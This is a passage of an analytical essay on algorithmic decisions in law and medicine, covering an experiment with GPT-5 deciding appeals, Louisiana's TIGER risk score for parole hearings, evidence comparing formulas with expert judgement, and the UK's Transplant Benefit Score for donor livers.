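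Posner is more doubtful. Students followed the law more closely than judges did in the war crimes case, and in his lecture he asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. A judge can also dislike the cap out of a belief that every injured person deserves full compensation, which is different from favouring a likeable plaintiff. The accident experiment found signs of dislike for the cap but not of favouritism towards likeable plaintiffs. An open standard is one way for the law to let judges weigh considerations such as full compensation. GPT-5 did not use that discretion in this case, because it gave South Dakota's standard as fixed a meaning as Wyoming's rule.

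A judge's departure from the law is easier to defend if the judge admits to it. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons, although it apparently affected their decisions. Most opinions in the accident case didn't mention how the cap would reduce the damages. An appeal court can't review unwritten reasons. But Posner makes a similar complaint about AI. A model gives plausible legal arguments, he says, but it isn't clear that they explain its decision. He adds that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, where judges present themselves as following the law. A model's formalism may therefore come partly from judges' habit of leaving out their other reasons.

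### Dissent and legal change

Courts also change the law, and disagreement among judges is part of how they do it. Fourteen state supreme courts in the United States have struck down caps like the one in the experiment. Kansas's court did so because the cap interfered with the right to a jury trial. These rulings show that courts could take the objection to caps seriously, and judges who always applied the existing law would have had no occasion to raise it. The rulings don't vindicate the judges who avoided the cap in the experiment, because they were asked to choose between two states' laws, not to rule on whether either was constitutional.

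The war crimes case has a similar history. The defendants in Spamann and Kloehn's experiment were stand-ins for Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff. In 2013 the appeals chamber reversed his conviction because the prosecution hadn't proved that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Judge Liu Daqun dissented on this point. Less than a year later, he presided over a bench that rejected the requirement in another case, and the experiment used that decision as the precedent supporting conviction. The precedent a formalist judge would have followed therefore depended on when the appeal arrived.

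A court could ask an AI system to write a dissent with each decision, which might help the losing party frame an appeal. Liu's dissent had a further effect because he held the view himself, had to defend it to colleagues, and would vote on the question again. Posner wants people to keep deciding close cases for a related reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

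## Parole in Louisiana: a risk score decides who gets a hearing

GPT-5 decided the appeals only in an experiment, but Louisiana uses a much simpler program to screen real prisoners for parole hearings. Parole is supervised release before the end of a sentence. The state's Committee on Parole has seven members and usually sits in panels of three, which interview the prisoner, listen to victims, police and relatives, and then vote. Since August 2024, a prisoner has needed a low risk score to get a hearing. A joint investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, published in April 2025, cited seven national experts who said that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population.

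### The vote before and after 2024

Louisiana has used the score in parole decisions since 2018. Until 2024, a prisoner needed only two of three votes if they met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. Other prisoners needed all three votes, but a panel could still free someone with a moderate or high score. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which became Act 11, replaced these rules and requires both a low-risk rating and a unanimous vote.

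| | Before August 2024 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed on a panel of three | Two if the prisoner met the conditions, otherwise three | Three |
| Low-risk rating | Needed for release by two votes | Needed for any parole |
| Time without a major disciplinary offence | 12 months, for release by two votes | 36 months |
| Wait for a new hearing after a refusal | Four years for certain serious crimes | Five years for most violent and sex crimes, three for many first violent offences |

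Requiring a unanimous vote instead of two votes out of three would by itself make release much less likely. If each of the three members independently has a 70% chance of favouring a prisoner's release, he is freed 78.4% of the time under the two-vote rule and 34.3% of the time under the unanimous rule.

A companion law ended parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place on or after 1 August 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024). The score rule therefore applies mostly to people who committed their crimes before that date.

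### What TIGER measures

The score comes from a program called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant. One of its creators, the lawyer Keith Nordyke, told ProPublica that it was meant to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend so that the prison could give them a lot of counselling, therapy and job training.

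The score was linked to parole early on, though. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) describes it as a guide to release decisions, and a low score helped some prisoners persuade the board. TIGER's developers complained that the previous tool rated nearly everybody as medium risk, so almost no one got out. Act 11 added the rule that a bad score absolutely bars parole.

The developers based the score on 15 years of records of what happened to more than 100,000 people after they left Louisiana's prisons. According to ProPublica, most of the factors in the score are in the person's past: crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Taking classes or working in prison doesn't change these factors. Act 11 also requires 100 hours of pre-release programmes, where the prison offers them, and three years without a major offence, but a prisoner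 who meets these requirements still can't get a hearing if his risk score is too high.

Risk tools don't have to work this way. Duwe's *The Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Minnesota Screening Tool* recounts that critics objected to older tools for relying on facts that can't change, and that designers began adding changeable ones in the 1980s. Some details of TIGER are also uncertain. The ACLU's *TIGER Algorithmic Audit*, a civil liberties group's project based on public records, lists several models, including one named "Dynamic Risk Model". The list doesn't show which model decides a prisoner's eligibility or what makes the "Dynamic Risk Model" dynamic.

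LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at "at least 80%", compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced, but doesn't define accuracy. The figure is impressive if the developers were predicting return to prison within five years, because about 42% of people returned in that time, so a program that always predicted "won't return" would have been right 58% of the time. But if they were predicting return within one year, and only 15% returned that soon, the same program would have been right 85% of the time. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many people with a moderate rating go on to reoffend, which a legislature would need to know to decide whether to bar them. Hamilton et al. (2024) also warn that providers of risk tools often present such statistics as stable when they aren't.

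### Calvin Alexander's cancelled hearing

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. His disciplinary record was clean, and in prison he had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and signed up for drug treatment. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. "It's like walking into a brick wall," he told ProPublica. He had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score.

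Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing took place in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had not broken the terms of his parole.

Allen's success doesn't prove that the score was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with his rating reoffend, 60 don't, and he may be one of the 60. All 100 have the same rating, so it can't be used to identify those 60. A hearing at least lets the board look for evidence of which group a person belongs to, although the board may not be any good at finding it.

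### How much of the fall the score explains

In January 2026 ProPublica and Verite News compared Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office with the two years before.

| | Two years before January 2024 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that ended in parole | 48% | 26% |

The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives slightly more cases for the later period (734) but the same number of paroles.

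The score affects how many people get a hearing, but it can't directly explain why panels now refuse more of the people they hear. There is no single correct way to divide the fall in paroles between fewer hearings and the lower grant rate, because the two changes multiply each other. If the board had held 714 hearings and granted parole at the old rate, it would have released about 343 people, which attributes 77% of the fall to fewer hearings. If it had held all 1,785 hearings and granted parole at the new rate, it would have released about 463, which attributes only 41% to fewer hearings.

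Even the fall in hearings has several causes. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that hearings did not resume until 20 March 2024, after new members had finished their training. The score rule took effect more than four months later. The requirement for a longer clean record also excludes some prisoners whatever their score. The pool of candidates was shrinking before Landry took office, because a 2017 reform had made many more people eligible and the board had since dealt with most of them. ProPublica found that the number of cases dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

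By its own count, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024. This is the clearest evidence of the score's own effect, but the true effect is probably larger, since people who know they are ineligible never get a hearing date to cancel. About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the total, had moderate or high ratings, but many of them would have been ineligible for parole anyway. Neither the board's reports nor ProPublica's articles give the number of prisoners who met every condition except the score.

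The parole board's membership has also changed. Landry appointed five of the seven members, and two of his appointees voted for parole in only about 21% of their cases. In July 2025 Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for armed robbery, qualified for a hearing under the score rule, and two of the three members hearing his case voted to release him. The third, a former sheriff who was one of those two appointees, voted no, and Charles stayed in prison because the vote had to be unanimous. The Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note* (2024) had predicted that the unanimity rule alone would reduce the number of paroles.

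### Courts and amendments

The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Act 11 appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Supreme Court asked whether a new parole rule creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana found that a tougher voting rule for parole in Texas might be unconstitutional (Clarke, *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*). But it rejected a challenge to Louisiana's changes to commutation, the power to shorten sentences, because the harm was too speculative (Prison Legal News, *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*). The harm from a bar on any hearing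 looks less speculative, but no court appears to have ruled on the TIGER requirement.

The legislature has kept the score rule. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) shows that lawmakers tidied the parole rules for people who committed their crimes as minors but left the low-risk condition in place. *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a summary of the year's session by Parole Project, a group that helps former prisoners, lists some modest relief but no change to the score rule. The relief includes giving prisoners whom the board has conditionally approved 24 months to finish required programmes before release, up from nine.

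### The case for a formula

Act 11 is a crude law, but a lot of evidence supports the idea of replacing a parole board with a formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, for outcomes including success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending. The experts did clearly better in at most one study.

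Parole was one of the earliest areas where a score was tested against expert judgement. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 Illinois parolees on 21 facts, giving one point for each favourable one, such as a short criminal record. The scores were slightly worse than prison psychiatrists at predicting who would succeed on parole but much better at predicting who would fail.

William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons in 2000. Statistical methods were clearly more accurate in 63, experts in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average the statistical methods were about 10% more accurate, and a 2006 meta-analysis led by Stefanía Ægisdóttir found a similar advantage of about 13%. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which weakens the case that a hearing gives the parole board a great advantage.

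John Carroll and colleagues followed prisoners whom Pennsylvania's parole board had released in the late 1970s. The parole interviewers' predictions had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of about 0.06 with what happened over the next year. A formula that used three facts had a correlation of about 0.22, which is still weak. One of those facts was how often the person had broken prison rules, so a formula can take conduct in prison into account.

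Most of these studies compared a formula with individual experts. By the jury theorem, a formula can be more accurate than every member of a committee and still be less accurate than the committee's majority vote. But parole panels are small, and their members all read the same file and watch the same interview, so a majority vote is probably not much more accurate than a single member's judgment.

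Noise, the variation in judgments of similar cases, is another argument for using a formula. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. The judges unanimously agreed on a prison term in only 3 of the 16 cases.

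The sentences for a given case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Part of this came from some judges being generally harsher than others (2.4 years), and the rest from judges reacting differently to particular cases (also 2.4 years). These components add as squares, as bias and noise do, so 2.4² + 2.4² is roughly 3.4². Averaging the sentences of three independent judges would cut the standard deviation to 3.4 / √3, or about 2.0 years, whereas a formula would give identical cases the same sentence.

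The judges worked from short descriptions, before federal sentencing guidelines limited their discretion. They might have disagreed less, or more, in real cases.

### The New York bail study

The best modern evidence concerns bail. When police arrest someone in New York City, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. Under state law at the time, the judge was supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, used data on about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from age, current charge and criminal record, without using race.

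They then simulated letting the algorithm choose whom to release. Missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court.

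A simulation like this has to deal with the selective-labels problem: researchers see outcomes only for people who were released. Suppose judges release young men only if their parents come to court with them. The released young men will have a good record, and an algorithm given their ages but not whether their parents came will rate young men in general as safe. If it then frees those whose parents stayed away, it may do much worse than its past accuracy suggests.

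Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Judges in New York receive cases more or less at random, so their defendants should be similar. Suppose a lenient judge releases 83 of every 100 defendants and 12 of them miss court, while a stricter judge releases 73 and 10 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 83 and let the algorithm jail the ten it considers riskiest. If more than two of those ten missed court, the algorithm has done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. Every outcome in the comparison was observed, because the lenient judge released all 83. The algorithm passed this test, but the test can't show what would happen if defendants whom even lenient judges jail were released.

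Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus applied similar methods to New York State's parole board, using data on people released between 2012 and 2015. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of new arrests. As one check for selective labels, they tested their predictions on prisoners who had been denied parole and left when their sentences ended.

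Selective labels are a smaller problem for TIGER than for bail, because most Louisiana prisoners go free without the board choosing them. The law releases them early for good behaviour, under good-time supervision. On average in 2024, the board had 15,732 people under this kind of supervision and 2,416 on parole. TIGER's developers could therefore learn from many people whom a cautious board would never have picked. But under Act 11, Louisiana no longer paroles anyone with a moderate score, so it will gather no further evidence on how such people do on parole.

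### What the score predicts and what the board decides

The studies support letting a formula choose whom to release as well as whom to keep. In Louisiana a bad score bars a prisoner from release, but a prisoner with a good score still needs the votes of all three committee members. To see how much this matters, suppose that a prisoner who would stay out of trouble has a 70% chance of a low-risk rating and a 70% chance of each member's vote. One who would reoffend has a 30% chance of the rating and a 40% chance of each vote. Both meet all the other conditions.

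| | Released under the old voting rules | Released under Act 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble | 65% | 24% |
| Would reoffend | 15% | 2% |

Act 11 prevents most of the bad releases but also most of the good ones. A legislature may want that, but Kleinberg and colleagues describe a more accurate way of selecting people, which could have put fewer of them in jail without increasing missed court dates.

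The score also estimates only whether someone will get into trouble again, which is a narrower question than the board's. That trouble may include crimes of very different gravity. When TIGER's developers studied past releases, they found that none of the second-degree murderers had returned to prison. A person with a long record of drug possession and missed curfews may therefore score worse than a murderer, although most people would consider it more important to prevent another murder. In 2021 the team was working on separate predictions for violent, property and drug offences.

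Many prisoners whom the score bars from parole will be released anyway on their good-time date. For them, the board faces a choice between supervised release now and release some years later. A prediction that a prisoner is 40% likely to reoffend doesn't settle that choice unless the extra years in prison would make him less likely to reoffend, or the public benefits enough from keeping him in prison in the meantime.

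The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole now reviews the cases of people whose scores bar them from a hearing. It does this shortly before they must be released by law, to see whether extra conditions of supervision would help. The board also reports that about 23% of the people it paroled returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners. Because the board chose whom to parole, the gap can't show how much parole itself helps, but it does suggest that the board, with whatever help it had from scores, wasn't choosing badly.

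### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that a formula misses. A formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema on Friday nights, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Alexander's blindness and wheelchair may be facts of this kind. They are rare enough that a model built on 100,000 ordinary releases could easily leave them out, and they plausibly make him less likely to sell drugs again.

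Meehl worried that experts would see too many cases as exceptions to a formula, and studies of officials who override risk scores mostly support him. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

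Overrides can also undo a reform without anyone deciding to end it. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges there overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. In Virginia, where judges saw risk scores at sentencing, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no overall fall in imprisonment or reoffending. The judges often showed leniency to young defendants, whom the score rated as risky because of their age. If they did so because they thought young people were less to blame, their leniency was not a prediction error.

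These results are a good reason to distrust a board that ignores scores whenever it likes. They don't support a total ban on overriding scores, because that also stops the minority who override well. Louisiana could have let panels hear a limited number of moderate-risk prisoners, recorded each member's reasons, and checked later whose exceptions had worked out. Before the law, some members treated a moderate score as disqualifying, while Tony Marabella, a former judge on the board, paid more attention to what the person had accomplished. Comparing their records might have shown which approach worked better.

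### Noise at the cut-off

Under Act 11, two prisoners with the same score get the same answer, which wasn't true of Alexander and Allen. But a cut-off makes small errors matter much more. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and anything above 40 counts as moderate. Suppose also that mistakes in old records and in the model's estimates scatter scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. A prisoner who ought to score 38 will then score above 40 about 34% of the time and be denied a hearing. Running the program again on the same file gives the same number, so it won't reveal the error. Researchers could find it only by checking the records, or by rebuilding the model from different data and counting how many people cross the cut-off.

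The score doesn't remove the noise among board members either, so a prisoner's chances still depend a good deal on who is drawn for the panel. If panels of three were drawn evenly from the seven members, 71% would include at least one of the two strictest appointees. A panel that must be unanimous can't grant parole more often than its strictest member votes for it, so those panels would release at most about 21% of the people they heard. The board's chair at the time voted for release nearly twice as often as those two appointees.

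### Race

Black people make up nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, about twice their share of the state's population. TIGER's factors could add to that disparity. Stevenson pointed out to ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it more often. A drug conviction may therefore partly reflect how heavily police patrolled someone's neighbourhood, and a work history partly reflects how many jobs were available.

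A score can pass one test of fairness and fail another. Suppose there are two groups of 100 prisoners. In both, 60% of the people with a bad rating reoffend and 20% of those with a good one do, so a rating indicates the same risk in either group. But 50 people in the first group get a bad rating, and only 25 in the second. In the first group, 20 of the 60 people who would not reoffend have a bad rating (33%). In the second, 10 of 70 do (14%). People who would not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to lose the chance of a parole hearing if they are in the first group. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can both indicate the same risk and have the same error rates in each group. Kleinberg and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved this after a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many American courts use.

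A risk tool can fail even the first test. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) cites research in which a tool's predictions were not equally valid across racial groups. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found no racial disparity among COMPAS defendants with the same risk level over short follow-up periods, but suggests that unequal housing, jobs and support may affect reoffending later.

Human boards can discriminate too, and a formula might do better. Laqueur and Copus estimated that New York's parole board could have eliminated racial disparities in release rates while releasing far more people. Assessing this in Louisiana would require simple counts of how many prisoners of each race have each rating and how many of them reoffend after release. The ACLU has set out to test whether TIGER's models apply equitably, but it has posted no results on its project page.

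## Donor livers in the United Kingdom: one score for competing values

Louisiana's score predicts only whether a prisoner will reoffend. A score that allocates donor livers ranks patients who all have a good claim to the same organ. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, reported 781 people on the liver list in its 2024/25 annual report. Some of them will die soon without a transplant, some have waited for years, and some would gain decades of life from a new liver while others would gain a few years. Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults on the list for offers of a large class of livers.

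### From zones to a national list

Before 2018, each transplant centre had first claim on livers from its own zone. *The trials and tribulations of liver allocation* (Lee, Johnston and Oniscu, 2020) describes how clinicians at the centre then chose among their own patients by size, blood group and need, which they judged with a blood-test score called UKELD. This helped keep journeys short, which is good for a liver on ice, but it also made a patient's chances depend partly on where they lived.

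According to NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), work on the new scheme began in November 2013, when a working group set out to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later the group recommended offering each liver to the patient who would gain most from it. Lee and colleagues report that a simulation using 629 donors from 2013 predicted that this would save 45 more lives a year.

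When a suitable donor dies, a central office now ranks patients across the country by score and offers the liver to a named patient, whose centre has 45 minutes to reply. Surgeons can refuse the liver for that patient, but they can't give it to another of their patients instead. Refusals are common enough that one patient had 34 offers, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

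The score doesn't cover every liver. Patients who will probably die within a week come first, as do some small groups such as children with a rare liver cancer. The scheme covers only livers from donors whom doctors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Livers from donors who die when their circulation stops, about a quarter of all transplants since 2018, still go to the centres, where clinicians choose who gets them.

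### Survival with and without a transplant

The score is the number of days the patient is predicted to survive after receiving this particular liver, minus the number predicted if the same patient stayed on the list without a transplant. The formula counts only the next five years. It uses 21 facts about the patient, including age and blood tests, and seven about the donor.

This invented example gives two patients' chances of being alive in each of the next five years. Adding up each patient's chances gives the expected number of years alive, since a 50% chance of living through a year counts as half a year.

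| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, 64, no transplant | 50% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Frank, with this liver | 95% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 4.50 |
| Maya, 30, no transplant | 85% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 2.60 |
| Maya, with this liver | 96% | 93% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 4.55 |

Frank gains 3.70 years, or about 1,350 days, and Maya gains 1.95 years, or about 710 days. Frank gets the offer.

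Now suppose the formula counts whole lifetimes. On average, Maya would live another 30 years with the liver and four without it, a gain of 26 years. Frank would live another 12 years with it and one without, a gain of 11. Maya now gets the offer because the formula counts more years, although neither patient's condition has changed.

The predictions come from survival regression, a fairly old statistical method in which each fact about a patient multiplies the risk of dying by some amount. Statisticians estimated those amounts from past patients. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, call the result AI because it comes from data and is too complex for doctors or patients to work out in their heads. A reader replied under their essay that calling such a regression "AI" is a kind of snake oil. The regression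 would count as AI under the Council of Europe's broad definition.

### Deaths on the waiting list

The scheme did what its designers wanted, at least at first. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

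The results in the ninety-month review, from October 2025, are less clear. The ranges below run from the best yearly group of patients to the worst.

| Died on the list or left it because they had become too ill | Joined before the scheme | Joined since |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

Since 2018, the share of patients who had a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list has ranged from 59% to 74%. The highest figure is much better than any from before 2018, but the lowest is slightly worse than the lowest from before. These years include the pandemic, when some centres closed for a time. Of the patients who joined in 2023/24, 61% had a transplant within a year.

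It is also hard to say how much of the early improvement came from the formula. The UK began offering livers nationally on the same day it introduced the score, so very ill patients in badly served regions could have gained under almost any sensible ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing explains part of the fall in deaths. A comparison with a national scheme that ranked people by UKELD alone would separate the two effects, but the UK never ran such a scheme.

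### Why older patients moved up

After 2018 more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, although the median age of adults joining the waiting list stayed between 54 and 56. To find out why, researchers applied the formula to the records of 1,808 patients assessed at Scotland's transplant unit in Edinburgh.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
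| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, yet the older patients scored nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Most transplant recipients survive most of the five years, so predicted survival after surgery, which is capped at five years, hardly varies. Despite its name, the benefit formula mostly measures how soon someone would die without a new liver.

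In the Edinburgh figures, many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very severe disease, to reach a winning score, while some older patients could have reached one with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were, which seems slightly too strong given these figures. BBC News reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that younger people waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

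The designers have a serious defence. If a 64-year-old will probably die this year and a 30-year-old will probably survive it, giving the liver to the older patient first prevents a death, and the younger one may get the next liver. Death rates on the list evened out across ages after the scheme began. Lee and colleagues warn that a longer horizon risks discriminating by age in the other direction, as happened with several proposals for allocating kidneys. Five years was also the longest period for which the designers had readily available follow-up data.

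Critics doubt that young patients do as well without a transplant as the formula predicts. Before 2018 the sickest patients tended to get livers first. They then dropped out of the data on waiting, so waiting looked safer than it was. The bail studies have a similar selective-labels problem. The statisticians tried to correct for it by giving extra weight to patients who resembled those who had left. But few people wait more than two years, so there is little data for the later part of the five-year prediction. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, explains that for the 2022 revision the working group instead used a survival curve it had estimated from other registries and clinical knowledge. The formula therefore includes a committee's judgment, though few patients would look for it there.

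A patient group raised the other objection in 2015, three years before the launch. It told the designers that a five-year cap undervalues what young people gain, and that a long wait can deprive them of a career or a family. Even perfect predictions wouldn't resolve this objection, because the disagreement is about how much those losses should count.

### Cancer and a long life on the list

The formula also produced results that looked plainly wrong. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, showed that it predicted a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For most of the first three years, the score rarely allocated a liver to anyone with cancer.

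The likely cause is that the designers fitted separate models to two different groups, patients with cancer and patients without it. Doctors often list cancer patients for a transplant because of the tumour, while the rest of the liver still works fairly well. In the data behind the original models, cancer patients had a median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, of 21, against 57 for the others. The models do take bilirubin into account, so this difference can't fully explain the problem, but it shows how little the two groups overlapped. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the absurdity appeared only when someone switched the diagnosis for the same patient.

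Surgeons led by Raj Prasad responded in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to the reader who commented on Narayanan's essay, they argued that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. That may justify ranking some of them lower, but it doesn't justify predicting that cancer lengthens life.

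NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring committee had raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting, and a working group began to re-examine the formula after a meeting in November 2019. The revised formula, introduced in October 2022, drew on 8,393 registrations up to 2016 instead of 4,827 up to 2012. In May 2023 the agency also dropped inpatient status from the formula. Both revisions kept the five-year cap.

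### Three rankings that go round in a circle

Errors like the cancer one can be fixed. The conflict between Maya and Frank is a different kind of problem, and aggregation theory has a famous result about it.

Suppose three patients could use the same liver. A is closest to death but would not live long even with a transplant. B would gain the most from it. C is the least ill but has waited longest.

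| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A | B | C |
| Benefit | B | C | A |
| Waiting time | C | A | B |

A committee that thinks all three criteria matter equally might compare patients in pairs and choose the one who ranks higher on two of the three. But patient A could beat B on urgency and waiting time, B could beat C on urgency and benefit, and C could beat A on benefit and waiting time. Then whoever gets the liver, another patient has a better claim on two criteria. Each criterion by itself still ranks the patients consistently, just as each judge in the discursive dilemma is consistent.

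The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer rule won't remove the difficulty. He was writing about people's preferences, but the mathematics is the same if criteria take the place of voters. With three or more patients and at least two criteria, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every combination of rankings.
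- **Collective ordering:** it always produces a complete ranking without circles.
- **Unanimity:** if every criterion puts one patient above another, so does the rule.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two patients depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single criterion that always prevails over the others.

A points system shows how easily a reasonable rule can violate independence. A committee might rank four patients by urgency, waiting time and benefit, giving three points for each first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a fourth. Urgency and waiting time both rank them A, B, C, D, while benefit ranks them B, C, D, A. B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points and A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, so B gets the liver. If C and D then leave the list and the committee scores the remaining two patients afresh, with one point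 for first place and none for second, A wins by two points to one. This violates independence because the choice between A and B depends on whether C and D are on the list, though neither of them would have received the liver.

The circle of three also contains the main step of the proof. Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions and that urgency and benefit together always prevail over waiting time. Both rank B above C, so the rule must too. If the rule also puts B above A, then benefit has prevailed alone, because the other two criteria prefer A. If it doesn't, then A is at least level with B and therefore above C, so urgency has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer C to A. Either way, one criterion has overruled both others on some pair of patients. A further argument, using unanimity and independence, shows that this criterion prevails on every pair, which makes it a dictator.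 Assuming that two criteria together always prevail is harmless because, by unanimity, all three together always do, and the same reasoning shrinks that winning group to a smaller one.

Dictatorship by a single criterion can be a sensible policy. Patients with days to live go to the top of the British list whatever the other criteria imply, and hardly anyone objects. Dictatorship is much less attractive for ranking the hundreds of patients below them, whose claims differ in several ways at once.

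### What a common scale leaves out

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A ranking can show that B would gain more than C, but not whether the difference is a week or ten years. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when a rule uses numbers, if each person's gain is measured on a separate scale. A rule can avoid it by comparing gains between people, so that one unit for A counts the same as one unit for B.

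The Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients on a single scale, the extra time alive each would gain from a transplant. If B would gain 3 years, C 2.5 and A half a year, the order is B, C, A. The ranking can't be circular, because if B's score is higher than C's and C's is higher than A's, B's is also higher than A's. Independence also holds, because no other patient's score affects whether B's is higher than C's.

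Treating a year of life as equal for everyone is a moral choice. One rival view, "fair innings", gives priority to the young because they have had less life so far. Lee and colleagues list other possible grounds for allocating livers, including first come, first served, and lower priority for people whose risky behaviour contributed to their illness. The score can include such considerations only if someone converts them into years of life.

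Suppose B has waited two months and C fourteen. B would gain six months more life than C, but C has waited a year longer. If the designers decide that a year of waiting counts for more than six months of life, C gets the liver; if less, B does. The formula therefore needs an exchange rate between waiting time and life gained. Past patients' records can't supply one, because they don't measure how much either should matter. The British designers left this trade-off out, and their scheme never aimed to equalise waiting times.

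Suffering is even harder to convert. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the list but asked for quality of life to count too. One patient, whose liver disease caused a constant itch, wrote, "I simply couldn't function due to not sleeping." Such an itch can ruin someone's life without shortening it much, so a survival score would give it little weight. Quality-adjusted life-years, which health economists use to combine length and quality of life, would count the itch. But they can also lower the priority of disabled people, because a year lived with a disability may score less than a year without one.

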